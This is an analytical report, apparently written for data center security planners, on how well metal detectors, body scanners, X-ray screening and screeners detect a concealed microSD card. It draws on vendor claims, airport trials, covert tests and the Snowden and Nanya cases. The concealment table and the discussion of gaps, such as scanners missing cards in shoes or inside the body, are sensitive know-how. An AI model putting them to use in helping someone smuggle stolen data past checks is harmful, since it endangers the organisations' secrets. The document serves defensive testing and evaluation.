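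Makers of metal detectors are more cautious about cards, or address them only indirectly. In *The upper hand*, Adams (2013) wrote that standard wands could hardly detect SIM cards until high-sensitivity models that transmit a continuous wave arrived. Adams owns a company that makes such models. The claim about standard wands agrees with the physics, since a SIM card's eight small contacts give less than a hundredth of the signal from the smallest aluminum sphere in the current test standard for wands. The claim about high-sensitivity models may also be right at very short range, but Adams gives no distance, and a few centimeters make an enormous difference for a wand.

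The Italian manufacturer CEIA, which sells more sensitive equipment for detecting electronics, says that electronic items are typically made of non-magnetic metals whose signals "standard security metal detectors simply cannot detect". In *SMD 600 Plus MI2*, CEIA claims that its portal for prisons and confidential meeting rooms detects standard and miniaturized cell phones with few unwanted alarms. Even a tiny phone is a much easier target than a memory card, because it has a battery and a circuit board several times the card's size. CEIA's *Data Center Security Screening & Access Control* recommends screening for restricted electronics in network operations centers, but it does not mention memory cards or give any figures.

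Metrasens, which makes ferromagnetic detectors, makes the strongest claim. In *Holistic Security Protocol*, Miorandi (2019), then a director at the company, wrote that with its technology "anything down to a small microSD card triggers an alert". Other descriptions of the company's products give larger examples. Mission Critical, a magazine for the data center industry, mentions USB flash drives and cell phones in describing the Proscreen 500. Metrasens' *Cellphone and Contraband Detector*, about a model for prisons, gives razors and tattoo needles as examples of very small items.

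| Claim | Smallest relevant item named | Main gap for a microSD card |
|---|---|---|
| Rohde & Schwarz, QPS201 | SD card | Nearly five times the area |
| Miorandi, ferromagnetic detectors | microSD card | No distance, and cards differ in how magnetic they are |
| Adams, continuous-wave wands | SIM card | No distance from the wand |
| CEIA, SMD 600 Plus MI2 | Miniaturized phone | Far more metal |
| Mission Critical, Proscreen 500 | USB flash drive | Often has a steel plug |

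None of these claims includes the card model or its position on the body. A buyer can make any of them testable by asking the vendor how many passes were made, how many alarms sounded, and how many sounded for the same people without the card.

### How far a ferromagnetic detector could sense a card

Miorandi's article puts the sensitivity of the technology at a millionth of the Earth's magnetic field, or about 0.05 nanotesla. This figure and the earlier estimate of 0.06 mm³ of nickel under the contacts make it possible to estimate the distance at which a card's magnetic field would reach that level.

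If the nickel were fully magnetized, it would change the field by about 6 nanotesla at 10 cm. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so it reaches 0.05 nanotesla at

10 cm × (6 / 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 50 cm.

If the Earth's field alone magnetized the nickel, the signal would fall to 0.05 nanotesla by 10 cm. Nickel plating with enough phosphorus to be non-magnetic would give no signal at any distance.

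The claim could hold for a card with strongly magnetized nickel, which could set off a detector with low enough noise as the person walks close by. But if the person passes with one side of the body 20 cm from the sensor and the other side 60 cm away, the signal from a card on the near side would, in the best case, be 15 times the stated sensitivity, and the signal from a card on the far side about half of it. If only the Earth's field has magnetized the nickel, the detector would miss the card on either side.

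A detector this sensitive would also respond to a lot of clothing. A steel underwire with 0.4 cm³ of metal, magnetized to only ten times the strength of the Earth's field, would produce a field above 0.05 nanotesla up to about 85 cm away. Steel in shoes would do the same. Miorandi presents the method as more reliable than walk-through metal detectors, but does not say how often it alarms on people carrying no electronics.

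The razors and needles in the prison listing are only weak evidence that cards can be detected, because they contain much more metal. A double-edged razor blade has roughly 0.6 grams of steel, with more than a thousand times the volume of the card's nickel. Even a steel needle 0.35 mm thick and 3 cm long has about 50 times the nickel's volume.

CEIA says that electronics are mostly non-magnetic, which contradicts Metrasens's claim that they have a magnetic signature. Metrasens is right about phones, but CEIA's description is closer to the truth for a bare memory card. The low signal that CEIA mentions is also a problem for its own machines.

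### How well people find objects in X-ray images of bags

The chance of finding an item in a bag depends on both the machine and the person watching its screen. Psychologists have studied the screener's task in detail, but with weapons and bombs as targets.

Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, measured how much a laptop interferes with the search for other items, which bears directly on memory cards. They randomly divided 80 certified screeners from a European airport into four groups of 20. A standard test beforehand showed no significant difference in skill between the groups.

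All groups saw the same 96 bags, each once with a threat and once without. Two groups saw the bags with the laptops still inside, and the other two saw separate images of the laptops and bags. Within each pair, one group had a single view of each item, and the other had five views spread over 50 degrees, which the machine could play as a short video. The threats were 24 guns, 24 homemade bombs, 24 knives and 24 other items such as electric shock devices. Apart from the guns, half of the threats were inside the laptops.

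The measure of performance, called A′, combines the hit rate H (the detection probability) with the false alarm rate F:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Pure guessing gives an A′ of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Mendes and colleagues withheld the scores for security reasons and published only the size of the differences. Even with the scores, readers could not work out the hit rate from A′ alone. A screener who finds 80 percent of threats with 10 percent false alarms scores 0.91, and so does one who finds 70 percent with 3 percent false alarms.

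Taking the laptops out had a large effect. On the researchers' scale, this means that whether laptops were in the bags accounted for at least 14 percent of the variation in scores. The extra views had a medium effect, between 6 and 13 percent. They helped about equally with and without laptops in the bags, so they couldn't make up for the drop in scores that laptops caused. Mendes and colleagues concluded that laptops should be taken out.

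This result probably applies even more strongly to memory cards. A bomb in a laptop has several parts, at least some of them dense, while a card appears as a faint rectangle among many similar shapes. The extra views would also help less in finding a card lying flat on a laptop, because the card hardly shifts relative to the laptop between views.

Mendes and colleagues built on earlier work that had identified three things that make a threat hard to find in an image: overlap with other objects, the complexity of the bag (the number and type of things in it), and the angle of the threat. People recognize things more easily from familiar angles, and studies found that screeners do better when a threat appears face-on than when it is turned. The researchers therefore showed half of the threats in the bags from difficult angles.

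In an X-ray image, a memory card is a pale rectangle when seen face-on and a thin dark line when seen edge-on. The line has more contrast but looks like a piece of wire or the edge of another object. Training images for operators should show both views. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) notes that many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality and that screeners need initial and recurrent training. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) notes that the contents of bags follow no fixed arrangement. Screeners therefore can't learn where in a bag to expect a card.

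### Why rare targets are easier to miss

Every bag in the experiment appeared once with a threat, so between a third and a half of the images contained one. At a data center, an operator could work for years without seeing a smuggled card. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare because they become more reluctant to call something a threat, even though they can still see the object.

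A simple model shows how much an operator's willingness to stop bags can affect detection. Suppose the suspicion that bags raise in an operator follows a bell curve, and bags with a card look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than bags without one. An operator who stops 10 percent of harmless bags would find 76 percent of the cards. If months without a find made the same operator stop only 2 percent of harmless bags, detection would fall to 48 percent, even though the machine, the cards and the operator's eyesight had not changed.

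Airports train and test screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the supervisor gets a record of hits and misses. A data center could use the same method if its scanner lets it add images of memory cards, because the images made for airports would train operators to look for guns. The added images have to show cards in realistic places, including next to other electronics. If they all showed a card alone among clothes, operators could score well without getting better at finding cards among electronics.

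The experiment was also easier than real work because the screeners had no time limit for each image and took a ten-minute break every half hour. An operator facing a queue at the end of a shift has less time for each image and less rest.

### Software that reads X-ray images

Software also has difficulty detecting small objects. In September 2026, Michael, Alansari and colleagues published results by object size in *DERA*. They first train their system to recognize prohibited items in general, then add a small module, trained on the outlines of those items, that sharpens its response to edges. They tested it on three public collections of bag images.

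The score is average precision. The software draws boxes around suspected objects and rates its confidence in each one. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more objects but adds more wrong boxes. Average precision summarizes this trade-off over all confidence levels, and 100 is perfect. "Small" objects cover an area of less than 32 × 32 pixels, and "large" objects cover at least 96 × 96.

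| Image collection | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDray | 14.0 | 61.6 | 73.7 |
| CLCXray | 31.6 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| STCray | 7.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 |

On PIDray, a collection that includes deliberately hidden items, the score for small objects is less than a fifth of the score for large ones. The edge module did raise the small-object score, which was only 9.4 for the system it was built on.

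A microSD card would count as small on most scanners. If each pixel covered 1 mm, the card would span 165 pixels, about a sixth of the upper limit for the small group. It would count as medium only if each pixel covered less than about 0.4 mm.

These scores are not detection probabilities, and they probably understate how well the software finds small objects. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true outline enough, and the published score is an average over ten minimum overlaps, from 50 to 95 percent. Suppose the software finds a card of 15 by 11 pixels but places the box two pixels too far to the right and two too low, an error that doesn't matter to a guard who will open the bag anyway. The overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, is just under 55 percent and meets only one of the ten minimums. The same error on an object of 100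 by 75 pixels leaves an overlap of 91 percent, which meets nine.

The number of small objects behind the scores is another weakness. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) compared ten detection systems on six public collections and counted the objects by size. In CLCXray's usual test set, only 3 of 1,421 objects are small. If Michael and colleagues used that set, their score of 31.6 says almost nothing. Across five of the collections, about 1.2 percent of the objects are small. (For the sixth, PIDray, the comparison lists every object as small, which can't be reconciled with the separate scores for medium and large objects in the table above.)

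None of the six collections has a category for memory cards or USB sticks. HiXray comes closest, with X-ray images from an international airport in which security staff marked laptops, tablets, phones, portable chargers and other objects. The best system reached an average precision of 86 when detections had to overlap the marked areas by at least 50 percent. This result is encouraging for finding phones in bags, but a data center can't infer much from it about finding cards, because only 3 of the 20,476 objects in the test set are small.

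The comparison also found that software tends to detect dense objects more easily than light ones, which again suggests that it finds metal tools more easily than thin electronics. Results were worst on a collection made to test systems trained on one X-ray machine and used on another. The best average precision there was 65 at the same 50 percent overlap, compared with 77 to 93 on the other collections. Differences in the objects may explain part of the gap, but an operator buying recognition software should still ask whether the developers trained it on images from the scanner model the operator uses.

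More specialized software isn't always better either. Adding any of three modules designed for X-ray images to a strong general-purpose system lowered its average score from 80 to about 73. The edge module of Michael and colleagues raised a different system's scores, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the module fits the system. Software may still be able to learn to find memory cards, but developers would need thousands of images of them, and the public collections have none labeled as memory cards.

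### Software for millimeter-wave images

Research on body scans has the same gap. *DEF-YOLO* (2025) describes a collection of 36,880 millimeter-wave images with 31 kinds of hidden object, including handguns, grenades, lighters and lipsticks. The resolution is 5 mm, so a lighter measuring 80 by 25 mm covers 80 cells and a microSD card covers fewer than 7.

Terahertz scanners also detect small objects poorly, although they use shorter waves than millimeter-wave scanners and can give finer images. *Research on concealed dangerous goods detection* (2024) introduced more than 12,000 terahertz images of people with ten kinds of hazardous item, and listed poor detection of small objects among the field's main weaknesses, along with low resolution and contrast.

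A few laboratory experiments have used flat or small objects. The prototype in *W-Band Active 3D Imaging System for Personal Security Inspection* scans an area of one square meter, and its developers used it to image a small metal ball, a knife and a transport card. A transport card of the usual credit-card size is about as thin as a microSD card but has 28 times the area. An image of an object that the experimenters placed themselves is also weak evidence of whether software would find it on a clothed person.

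*Imageless Contraband Detection Using a Millimeter-Wave Dynamic Antenna Array* (2024) describes a 75 GHz system with rotating antennas that protects privacy by never forming an image of the body. A classifier uses simple statistics of the measurements to detect whether a person is carrying something. It was right more than 90 percent of the time in tests with a gun-shaped metal object under a real person's clothes. The researchers expect the system to work for smaller and non-metallic objects if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. But a memory card is so small that its signal would be hard to separate from the effect of a fold in a shirt.

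### Why results for knives and guns don't carry over

Most of the good results in this field are for weapons. A machine or operator that does well with knives may not do well with memory cards, because a knife is much easier for any of these machines to detect.

A steel blade 2 mm thick removes about 85 percent of a 60 keV X-ray beam, while the copper and silicon in a microSD card remove about 6 percent. *You Should Be the Specialist!*, a 2016 study of airport screeners, reports that guns and knives can appear as black shapes that seem to pop out of the picture and end the search at once. To find a card, the operator has to look at the right place and notice a slight change in shade.

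Memory cards are also harder to recognize than weapons because they are smaller. A blade 15 cm long and 2.5 cm wide covers about 23 times the area of a card, so another object in the bag may hide part of the blade and still leave a recognizable outline. A laptop's battery can cover the whole card. A card's shape is also less distinctive than a weapon's, because electronics contain many small rectangular parts.

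A metal detector can induce large currents in the solid metal of a knife or gun, but the copper in a card may be in many separate pieces, which would limit the currents.

Even a test with another small object, such as a bullet, would not account for the fact that airports treat bullets as threats and memory cards as harmless. Airport screeners see cameras, phones and memory cards all day and rightly let them through. Software trained on airport images learns to do the same, because the people who label the images don't mark memory cards as threats. A data center that hires experienced airport screeners, or buys software that did well at an airport, is therefore getting people and programs that have learned to ignore memory cards.

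## False alarms and missed items at working checkpoints

Airports and prisons have screened far more people than any laboratory test. In airport trials in 2010 and 2011, millimeter-wave scanners alarmed on roughly 40 to 70 percent of passengers. In covert tests at American airports a few years later, screeners reportedly missed most of the mock weapons and explosives. The airport officers weren't looking for memory cards, but their results show how much false alarms and missed items depend on clothing, the search after an alarm and what a site counts as a false alarm.

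### The Hamburg trial

Germany's interior ministry tested two millimeter-wave scanners at Hamburg airport from September 2010 to July 2011. Automated target recognition software read the scans, and officers searched the people it flagged. More than 800,000 passengers volunteered, according to ABC News.

The press reported three different false alarm figures. In DW's *Technology trashed*, sources put the share of passengers wrongly flagged for a hand search at up to 49 percent, and the share with prohibited items in their pockets at 15 percent. ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, gave a false alarm rate of 54 percent. DW's *Sub-par scanning* cited a German newspaper that reported unnecessary alarms in seven out of ten cases.

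The highest figure, seven in ten, may be the share of passengers who set off any alarm, including those caused by an item. If 54 percent of passengers set off an alarm with nothing to find, and another 15 percent had an item that caused one, the scanners alarmed on 69 percent of passengers.

The two lower figures are shares of all passengers, but a false alarm rate should count only people without a target item. By DW's figures, 85 percent of passengers had no prohibited item. If the wrongly flagged passengers all belonged to that group, the false alarm rate was about 58 to 64 percent.

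At that rate, a passenger with a memory card in a pocket would probably have set off the scanner even if the software had not reacted to the card. Interior Minister Hans-Peter Friedrich praised the scanners' "high detection performance" but decided they were not ready for general use. Without a published detection rate, nobody outside the ministry can tell how much of that performance came from the scanners raising an alarm for most people.

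Layers of cloth, boots, zippers and pleats caused false alarms, as physics predicts, and so did sweaty armpits. The passenger's posture caused the false alarm in 10 percent of cases. According to a police report that DW cited, the scanners also gave more than one false alarm in 35 percent of 730,000 cases. If this refers to repeated scans of the same person, scanning again often failed to clear a false alarm, which would make sense because the pleat or zipper is still there.

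German police began using a newer generation of scanners at Frankfurt in November 2012 for passengers flying to North America. According to The Local's *Frankfurt airport deploys full-body scanners* (2012), they justified the decision by saying that performance had improved since Hamburg.

### The trial in Sydney and Melbourne

Australia ran a shorter trial at Sydney airport from 2 to 19 August 2011 and at Melbourne airport from 5 to 30 September. Passengers could volunteer for a millimeter-wave scan instead of walking through a metal detector. *The use of body scanners for aviation security screening in Australia* (Australian Department of Infrastructure and Transport, 2012) reported more than 23,000 scans, nearly 60 percent of which cleared the passenger immediately. The department wanted to learn how the scanners would affect passenger flow. It did not test detection because it considered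 the technology proven.

Slightly more than 40 percent of scans therefore led to a follow-up. The share of these alarms that were false depends on whether a forgotten hair clip counts as a target. At an airport it doesn't, so nearly all of them were false.

A data center might prefer to know how often the scanner alarmed on people who had nothing left to take off. *Sydney, Melbourne Airports now using full body scanners* (Walton, 2012) gives figures from the official trial report that allow a rough estimate. Officers found 230 removable items per 1,000 scans. Even if every item was on a different person and caused an alarm, the items would explain only 23 of the roughly 40 alarms per 100 scans. The other 17 alarms came from the remaining 77 scans, a false alarm rate of about 22 percent. The true rate was higher if some passengers had several items.

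Walton also reports that passengers were six times more likely to set off a body scanner than a metal detector. This suggests that the airports' metal detectors went off for about 7 percent of people. The detectors found 49 removable items per 1,000 scans, so forgotten metal could explain most of those alarms. But the detectors were set to find weapons rather than memory cards.

Pockets, jeans studs, zippers, buttons, folds, baggy clothes and sequins were among the most common clothing-related causes of body scanner alarms. Among removable items, hair clips accounted for 21 percent of alarms, jewelry for 20 percent and currency for 17 percent. The scanners of 2011 could therefore flag some quite small objects. This is only weak evidence that they could flag memory cards, because hair clips and most coins are thicker than a microSD card, and nobody counted the clips and coins that passed without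 an alarm.

### Software, body size and headwear

A British study found a false alarm rate of 5 percent for an X-ray body scanner, which ProPublica contrasts with the 54 percent in Germany. The gap may have more to do with how the scans were read than with the type of radiation. British airports at the time had officers in a separate room view the images, whereas software read the scans in Hamburg.

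American tests support this explanation. In *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed laboratory tests conducted from 2009 to 2012 on body scanners used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Scanners with automated target recognition had a higher false alarm rate than those whose images an officer viewed.

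| Trial | Who read the scan | Share of people | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, millimeter-wave | Software | 58–64% | Alarms on people without prohibited items |
| Australia, millimeter-wave | Software | About 40% | All alarms |
| Australia, millimeter-wave | Software | At least 22% | Alarms on people with nothing to remove |
| Australia, metal detector | No image | About 7% | All alarms |
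| British study, X-ray | Probably an officer | 5% | False alarms |

Overweight and obese people also set off more false alarms than people of normal weight, as did people wearing turbans or wigs. GAO had to leave the rates out of its public report, so a data center cannot use them to predict its own. It can include people of different builds and people who wear head coverings in its trial, because testing only slim, bareheaded volunteers would probably give too low an average.

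TSA set a required false alarm rate but did not make it one of the key requirements for accepting or rejecting a scanner. A data center should be stricter, since frequent false alarms put pressure on managers to reduce the scanner's sensitivity later.

The deployed scanners could record how many people they scanned, how many set off an alarm and where on the body. TSA headquarters did not collect or analyze these records. Even if it had, it could not have assumed that every alarm was false when the officer found nothing, because, as GAO points out, the officer may have missed an item.

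This ambiguity matters for memory cards because they are easy to miss in a pat-down. Suppose a scanner alarms on 80 of 100 hidden cards and guards find 40 of those 80. The checkpoint's log will then show the other 40 correct detections as false alarms. If the vendor uses that log to train the software to alarm less often, it may stop alarming on cards.

### Newer scanner software

The Hamburg and Australian trials are now 15 years old, and the software has improved since. A TSA official told a House subcommittee, probably in October 2023, that a new algorithm the agency had introduced cuts false alarms by 50 percent and improves detection (Defense Daily, *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*).

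A 50 percent reduction in alarms is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Halving Hamburg's 54 percent rate would leave 27 percent, or 135 alarms in a 500-person shift, while halving a 10 percent rate would leave 5 percent, or 25 alarms.

The update also removed a source of error unrelated to concealed objects. Officers previously had to choose a passenger's gender before each scan. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that transgender passengers may set off alarms in the groin and chest areas. With the new software, officers press a single gender-neutral button.

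Better detection here means better detection of threats to aircraft. If the developers reduced false alarms partly by making the software ignore small anomalies, the scanners may now be worse at finding memory cards.

Screening machines can also get worse at detection after installation. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2023) repeated a 2019 warning about this and found that TSA still didn't ensure that machines met detection requirements once they were in airports. A data center that tests its scanner only on delivery would likewise not know whether it still met requirements later.

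### The covert tests of 2015

Missed items, unlike false alarms, go unnoticed at the checkpoint, so counting them requires testers to carry known objects through without warning the officers. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the department's internal watchdog, runs these tests at American airports.

In 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General tested body scanners, their recognition software and the officers who responded to alarms, according to the summary of its *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). The results are classified, but officials briefed on them told Fishel, Thomas and colleagues that TSA failed 67 of 70 tests, in which investigators carried mock explosives or banned weapons (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015).

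Three successes in 70 tests is a detection rate of about 4 percent. With so few tests, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percent. The leaked account may also not be accurate in every detail. It mentions "dozens" of airports, but John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress the tests took place at eight.

Roth (2015), in *TSA: Security Gaps*, also reported that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, and that results were consistent across airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. The auditors' lack of special knowledge answers an objection that TSA's chief had raised in 2013 about the agency's own testers, whom he called "super terrorists" because they knew the procedures so well. That objection would carry little weight for a data center, where an employee who passes the same guards every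 day also learns the procedures, so informed testers are more realistic.

Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, but did not say how many belonged to each. In one case that Fishel and colleagues describe, a metal detector alarmed on an investigator, but the officer who then did the pat-down missed a fake explosive device taped to the investigator's back, so the failure was in the search. A pat-down can therefore also miss a card 1 mm thick.

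The overall detection rate alone doesn't show whether a checkpoint needs a better machine or better searches. A rate of 4 percent could mean that the machine alarms on only 5 percent of items and officers find 80 percent of those, so the checkpoint needs a better machine. It could also mean that the machine alarms on 80 percent of items and officers find only 5 percent of those, so the checkpoint needs better searches.

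The results did not surprise TSA. Roth told a House subcommittee that the agency's own tests had produced similar ones, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

### Later covert tests

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017 and found weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures. The unclassified summary of *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) gives no figures. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that checkpoints failed more than half of the tests. Asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark."

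The same source described this as an improvement on 2015, and it may have been. If checkpoints missed 80 percent of items, they caught about one in five, compared with one in 23 in 2015. But the 80 percent figure is one person's approximate answer, and the items in one round may have been harder to find than those in the other.

A smaller set of tests at Minneapolis-St. Paul airport included a rare example of a machine fault. A local television station reported that officers failed nine of 12 tests and passed two, according to Defense Daily. The remaining test was inconclusive because a body scanner had not detected simulated explosives strapped to the tester, which sources blamed on poor calibration. For a site that wants to know whether contraband gets through, that test was a miss whatever the cause, and leaving out such cases would make the checkpoint look better than it is.

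Checked baggage screening has had similar trouble. Roth told Congress that covert tests in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again found problems with staff, procedures and equipment.

In the latest round, the inspector general's testers questioned whether checkpoint technology could detect threats in shoes, which TSA had stopped requiring passengers to take off in 2025. The classified report came out that November. Many of the body scanners could not fully scan shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. No failure rate is public. A data center that relies on a body scanner should test footwear separately, because a "full-body" scan may not include it.

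CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that DHS had restricted a key finding of this report to 13 people, not including TSA's leaders. The people who ran the checkpoints therefore could not fix the weakness, because they weren't allowed to read about it. Data centers also have reasons to keep test results secret, but the people who set the machines and train the guards need to see them.

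TSA also runs its own covert tests, and GAO auditors observed 26 of them for a 2019 report, *Aviation Security*. The report found that TSA had improved its testing, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses the tests revealed had not fully worked.

Drills are less informative than covert tests if nobody checks how hard the drills are. TSA required airports to run weekly drills with inert bombs and bomb parts. According to GAO, almost half of the airports with body scanners reported no drills on those machines from March 2011 through February 2013. TSA headquarters later tracked each airport's pass rate but not its number of drills. TSA officials acknowledged that airport managers could get a high pass rate by running a few easy drills.

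### What prison seizure counts leave out

Prisons are closer to data centers than airports are in one respect, because prison officers look for phones and SIM cards. Prisons also use transmission X-ray body scanners, which airports mostly don't. But the official results are mainly counts of what officers found.

The British government credits the scanners in men's prisons in England and Wales with stopping more than 10,000 smuggling attempts, but that count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. If the scanners caught 90 percent of attempts, about 1,100 succeeded. If they caught 20 percent, about 40,000 did. The number of SIM cards found likewise doesn't show how many got through.

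The number of finds per scan is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when officers get better at reading images and when more people try to smuggle something. Similarly, if finds drop by half in the year after a prison installs a scanner, the machine may be deterring smugglers, or smugglers may have switched to throwing packages over the wall.

The share of alarms that searches confirm at a prison can't be applied to a data center, because it depends on how many people carry contraband. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scanner alarms on 80 percent of people with contraband and 10 percent of people without it, and that searches find everything. If one prisoner in 50 has contraband, 1,000 scans produce 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so searches confirm 14 percent. At a data center where one departing employee in 100,000 has a stolen card, about one alarm in 12,500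 would be correct. The scanner performs equally well in both places, but the data center's guards could easily conclude that every alarm is false.

A prison can estimate what it misses by thoroughly searching a random sample of the people the scanner cleared. Say it scans 10,000 people, 1,000 set off an alarm, and officers find contraband on 50 of them. The officers then search 500 of the 9,000 cleared people and find two more items. That suggests about 36 missed items among all 9,000, so the checkpoint caught 50 of 86, or 58 percent. Because the sample turned up only two items, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28 to 92 percent.

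The same method could show a data center how many forgotten phones and USB sticks get past its guards. It would not work for stolen memory cards, which are far too rare to turn up in a random sample, so the site has to send in its own testers carrying memory cards.

### Passengers and employees

Data center employees go through the same checkpoint every working day, so they can learn which shoes and trousers set off the machine and leave them at home. Their false alarm rate may therefore fall within a few weeks to well below the airport figures, because most airport passengers go through a particular checkpoint only occasionally and may be wearing anything.

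However, an employee who sets off a false alarm on the scanner because of body size, a turban or a medical device will probably do so again the next day. If a machine alarms on 10 percent of a 500-person shift, it might stop a different 50 people each day or largely the same 50.

If the alarms are spread evenly, guards search each employee about once every ten shifts, which is a useful deterrent even when the alarms are false. If the alarms always fall on the same 50 people, guards will come to expect them and may search less carefully, so they could mistake a card on one of those people for the usual false alarm. They would almost never search the other 450. A site can find out which pattern it has by logging alarms by person and body area. An airport has little reason to keep such a log because it scans strangers.

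## Concealment and reported cases of devices carried past checks

Whether a machine can register a microSD card depends partly on where the card is. In the table, "yes" means only that the card changes what the machine measures. The change may be too small to set off an alarm or for an operator to notice.

| Where the card is | Portal | Wand | Ferromagnetic detector | Millimeter-wave scanner | Transmission X-ray scanner | Baggage X-ray |
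|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose in clothing | Yes, weakly: little copper | Yes: the coil comes close | Only if its nickel is magnetic | Yes: waves pass through cloth | Yes: faint shadow | Only if the clothing goes on the belt |
| Beside permitted metal | Yes, but the signals combine | Yes, but the signals combine | Only if its nickel is magnetic; steel adds a signal | Yes, where the waves reach it | Yes: the shadows add up | Yes: the shadows add up |
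| In footwear | Yes, weakly, if the field covers the feet | Yes: the coil comes close | Only if its nickel is magnetic | Depends on the shoe and the area scanned | Yes, if the scan covers the feet | Yes, if the shoes go on the belt |
| Inside a carried object | Yes, weakly: the field passes through nonmetals | Yes, if the coil comes close | Only if its nickel is magnetic | Only if the waves pass through the object | Yes: X-rays pass through most objects | Yes: X-rays pass through most objects |
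| Inside the body | Yes, weakly: the field passes through flesh | Yes, weakly: flesh adds distance | Only if its nickel is magnetic | No: waves stop at the skin | Yes: faint shadow among the anatomy | Not used on people |

In the table, the ferromagnetic detector's results hardly change with where the device is hidden, because cloth and flesh barely affect a steady magnetic field. The millimeter-wave scanner's results change the most, so a site that relies on one needs another check for shoes, bags and the inside of the body.

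A site can also use the table as a checklist, testing each combination marked "yes" with its own card, machine and guards. The second row supports divestment, because a card is easier to detect once people have removed their permitted metal items.

Reported thefts by employees provide evidence from real workplaces, but public accounts seldom describe the checkpoint in enough detail to show why it failed.

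### Snowden's memory cards

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large archive of its secret documents. Officials and Snowden have given different accounts of how the files left the building.

In June 2013, unnamed officials said that Edward Snowden had used a thumb drive to take files out of the National Security Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden smuggled out data on thumb drive, officials say* (2013). The agency supposedly barred such drives from its premises, but GBH's *Officials* (2013) reported in September that some of its computers still had USB ports that accepted them. By then, officials would not tell NPR how Snowden had taken the files out, because the investigation was still going on.

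According to Electrospaces' detailed and very critical *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden's 2019 memoir says that he copied the files onto miniSD and microSD cards and carried the cards past the security checks on several occasions. MiniSD is an obsolete format with about two and a half times the area of microSD. At home, Snowden moved the files to a single larger drive.

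The two accounts may be partly compatible. A computer usually registers a memory card in a USB reader as a removable USB drive, so investigators working from computer logs could have taken a card for a thumb drive. Snowden also packed several thumb drives of NSA documents for the trip to Hong Kong, where the journalists received the archive. Neither point proves that the memoir is right. The memoir is the more specific account, but Snowden has the most interest in how the story is told, and he published it six years after the events.

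According to the memoir, the cards contain so little metal that they hardly trigger metal detectors. Physics supports this for a portal set to find weapons, but does not show that Snowden walked through one with a card. Electrospaces's summary of the memoir mentions security checks and guards, but not the make or threshold of any detector or how often guards searched people who were leaving. The exit may have had no metal detector, or a detector may have alarmed and a guard waved Snowden through.

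Press descriptions of the site do not settle the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Edward Snowden shows evolution of smuggling secrets* describes chain-link fences, barbed wire and massive entrance gates, which keep strangers out but cannot detect a card in an employee's pocket. It also describes a building that opened in 2012, where Snowden worked for only about a month in spring 2013, after working in an older underground complex, the Kunia Tunnel. According to a congressional report cited by Electrospaces, Snowden had to return to the old desk in the tunnel after hours to get files out, even after changing jobs. The relevant exit is therefore probably the one at the tunnel.

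The memoir also says that a single card could take up to eight hours to fill. Copying therefore left far more time to catch the theft than the walk past the guards did. Cards are faster now, but they also hold more. At 30 MB per second, a minimum speed that many current cards guarantee, filling a 2TB card takes about 18.5 hours. Copying 100GB, the size that RAND's cautious assumption gives for a 1TB model, takes just under an hour. Software that blocks or reports writing to removable media can stop or reveal the theft during that time, whether or not the metal detector at the door can find the card.

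### The camera at Nanya

In August 2026, prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at the Taiwanese memory chip maker Nanya Technology who had allegedly filmed documents about the company's manufacturing process while looking for a better-paid job in China. The engineer resigned in February, then entered restricted offices late at night or early in the morning on March 28, April 4 and April 5 with an action camera hidden among snacks. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks* identifies the camera as an Insta360 X4 Air.

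Reports of this case do mention an entry check, but they describe it differently. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* mentions only "security checks". 趙 (2026), in *南亞科工程師謀求中國高薪 攝影機藏零食堆「偷拍機密」被起訴*, a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, says that the camera got past a scan at a security gate. SETN's *想高薪跳槽中國！南亞科工程師把零食當成道具 離譜竊密手法曝* also mentions a security gate and calls the check a metal check. None of the reports describes a check on the way out.

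An action camera has a battery, lenses and circuit boards, so it should be much easier to detect than a bare memory card. If the gate was a metal detector and the camera went through it, the most likely explanations are a high alarm threshold or an alarm that nobody followed up properly. But the snacks may have bypassed the gate, or a guard may have checked them only by eye, so it is unclear whether the machine or the procedure was at fault.

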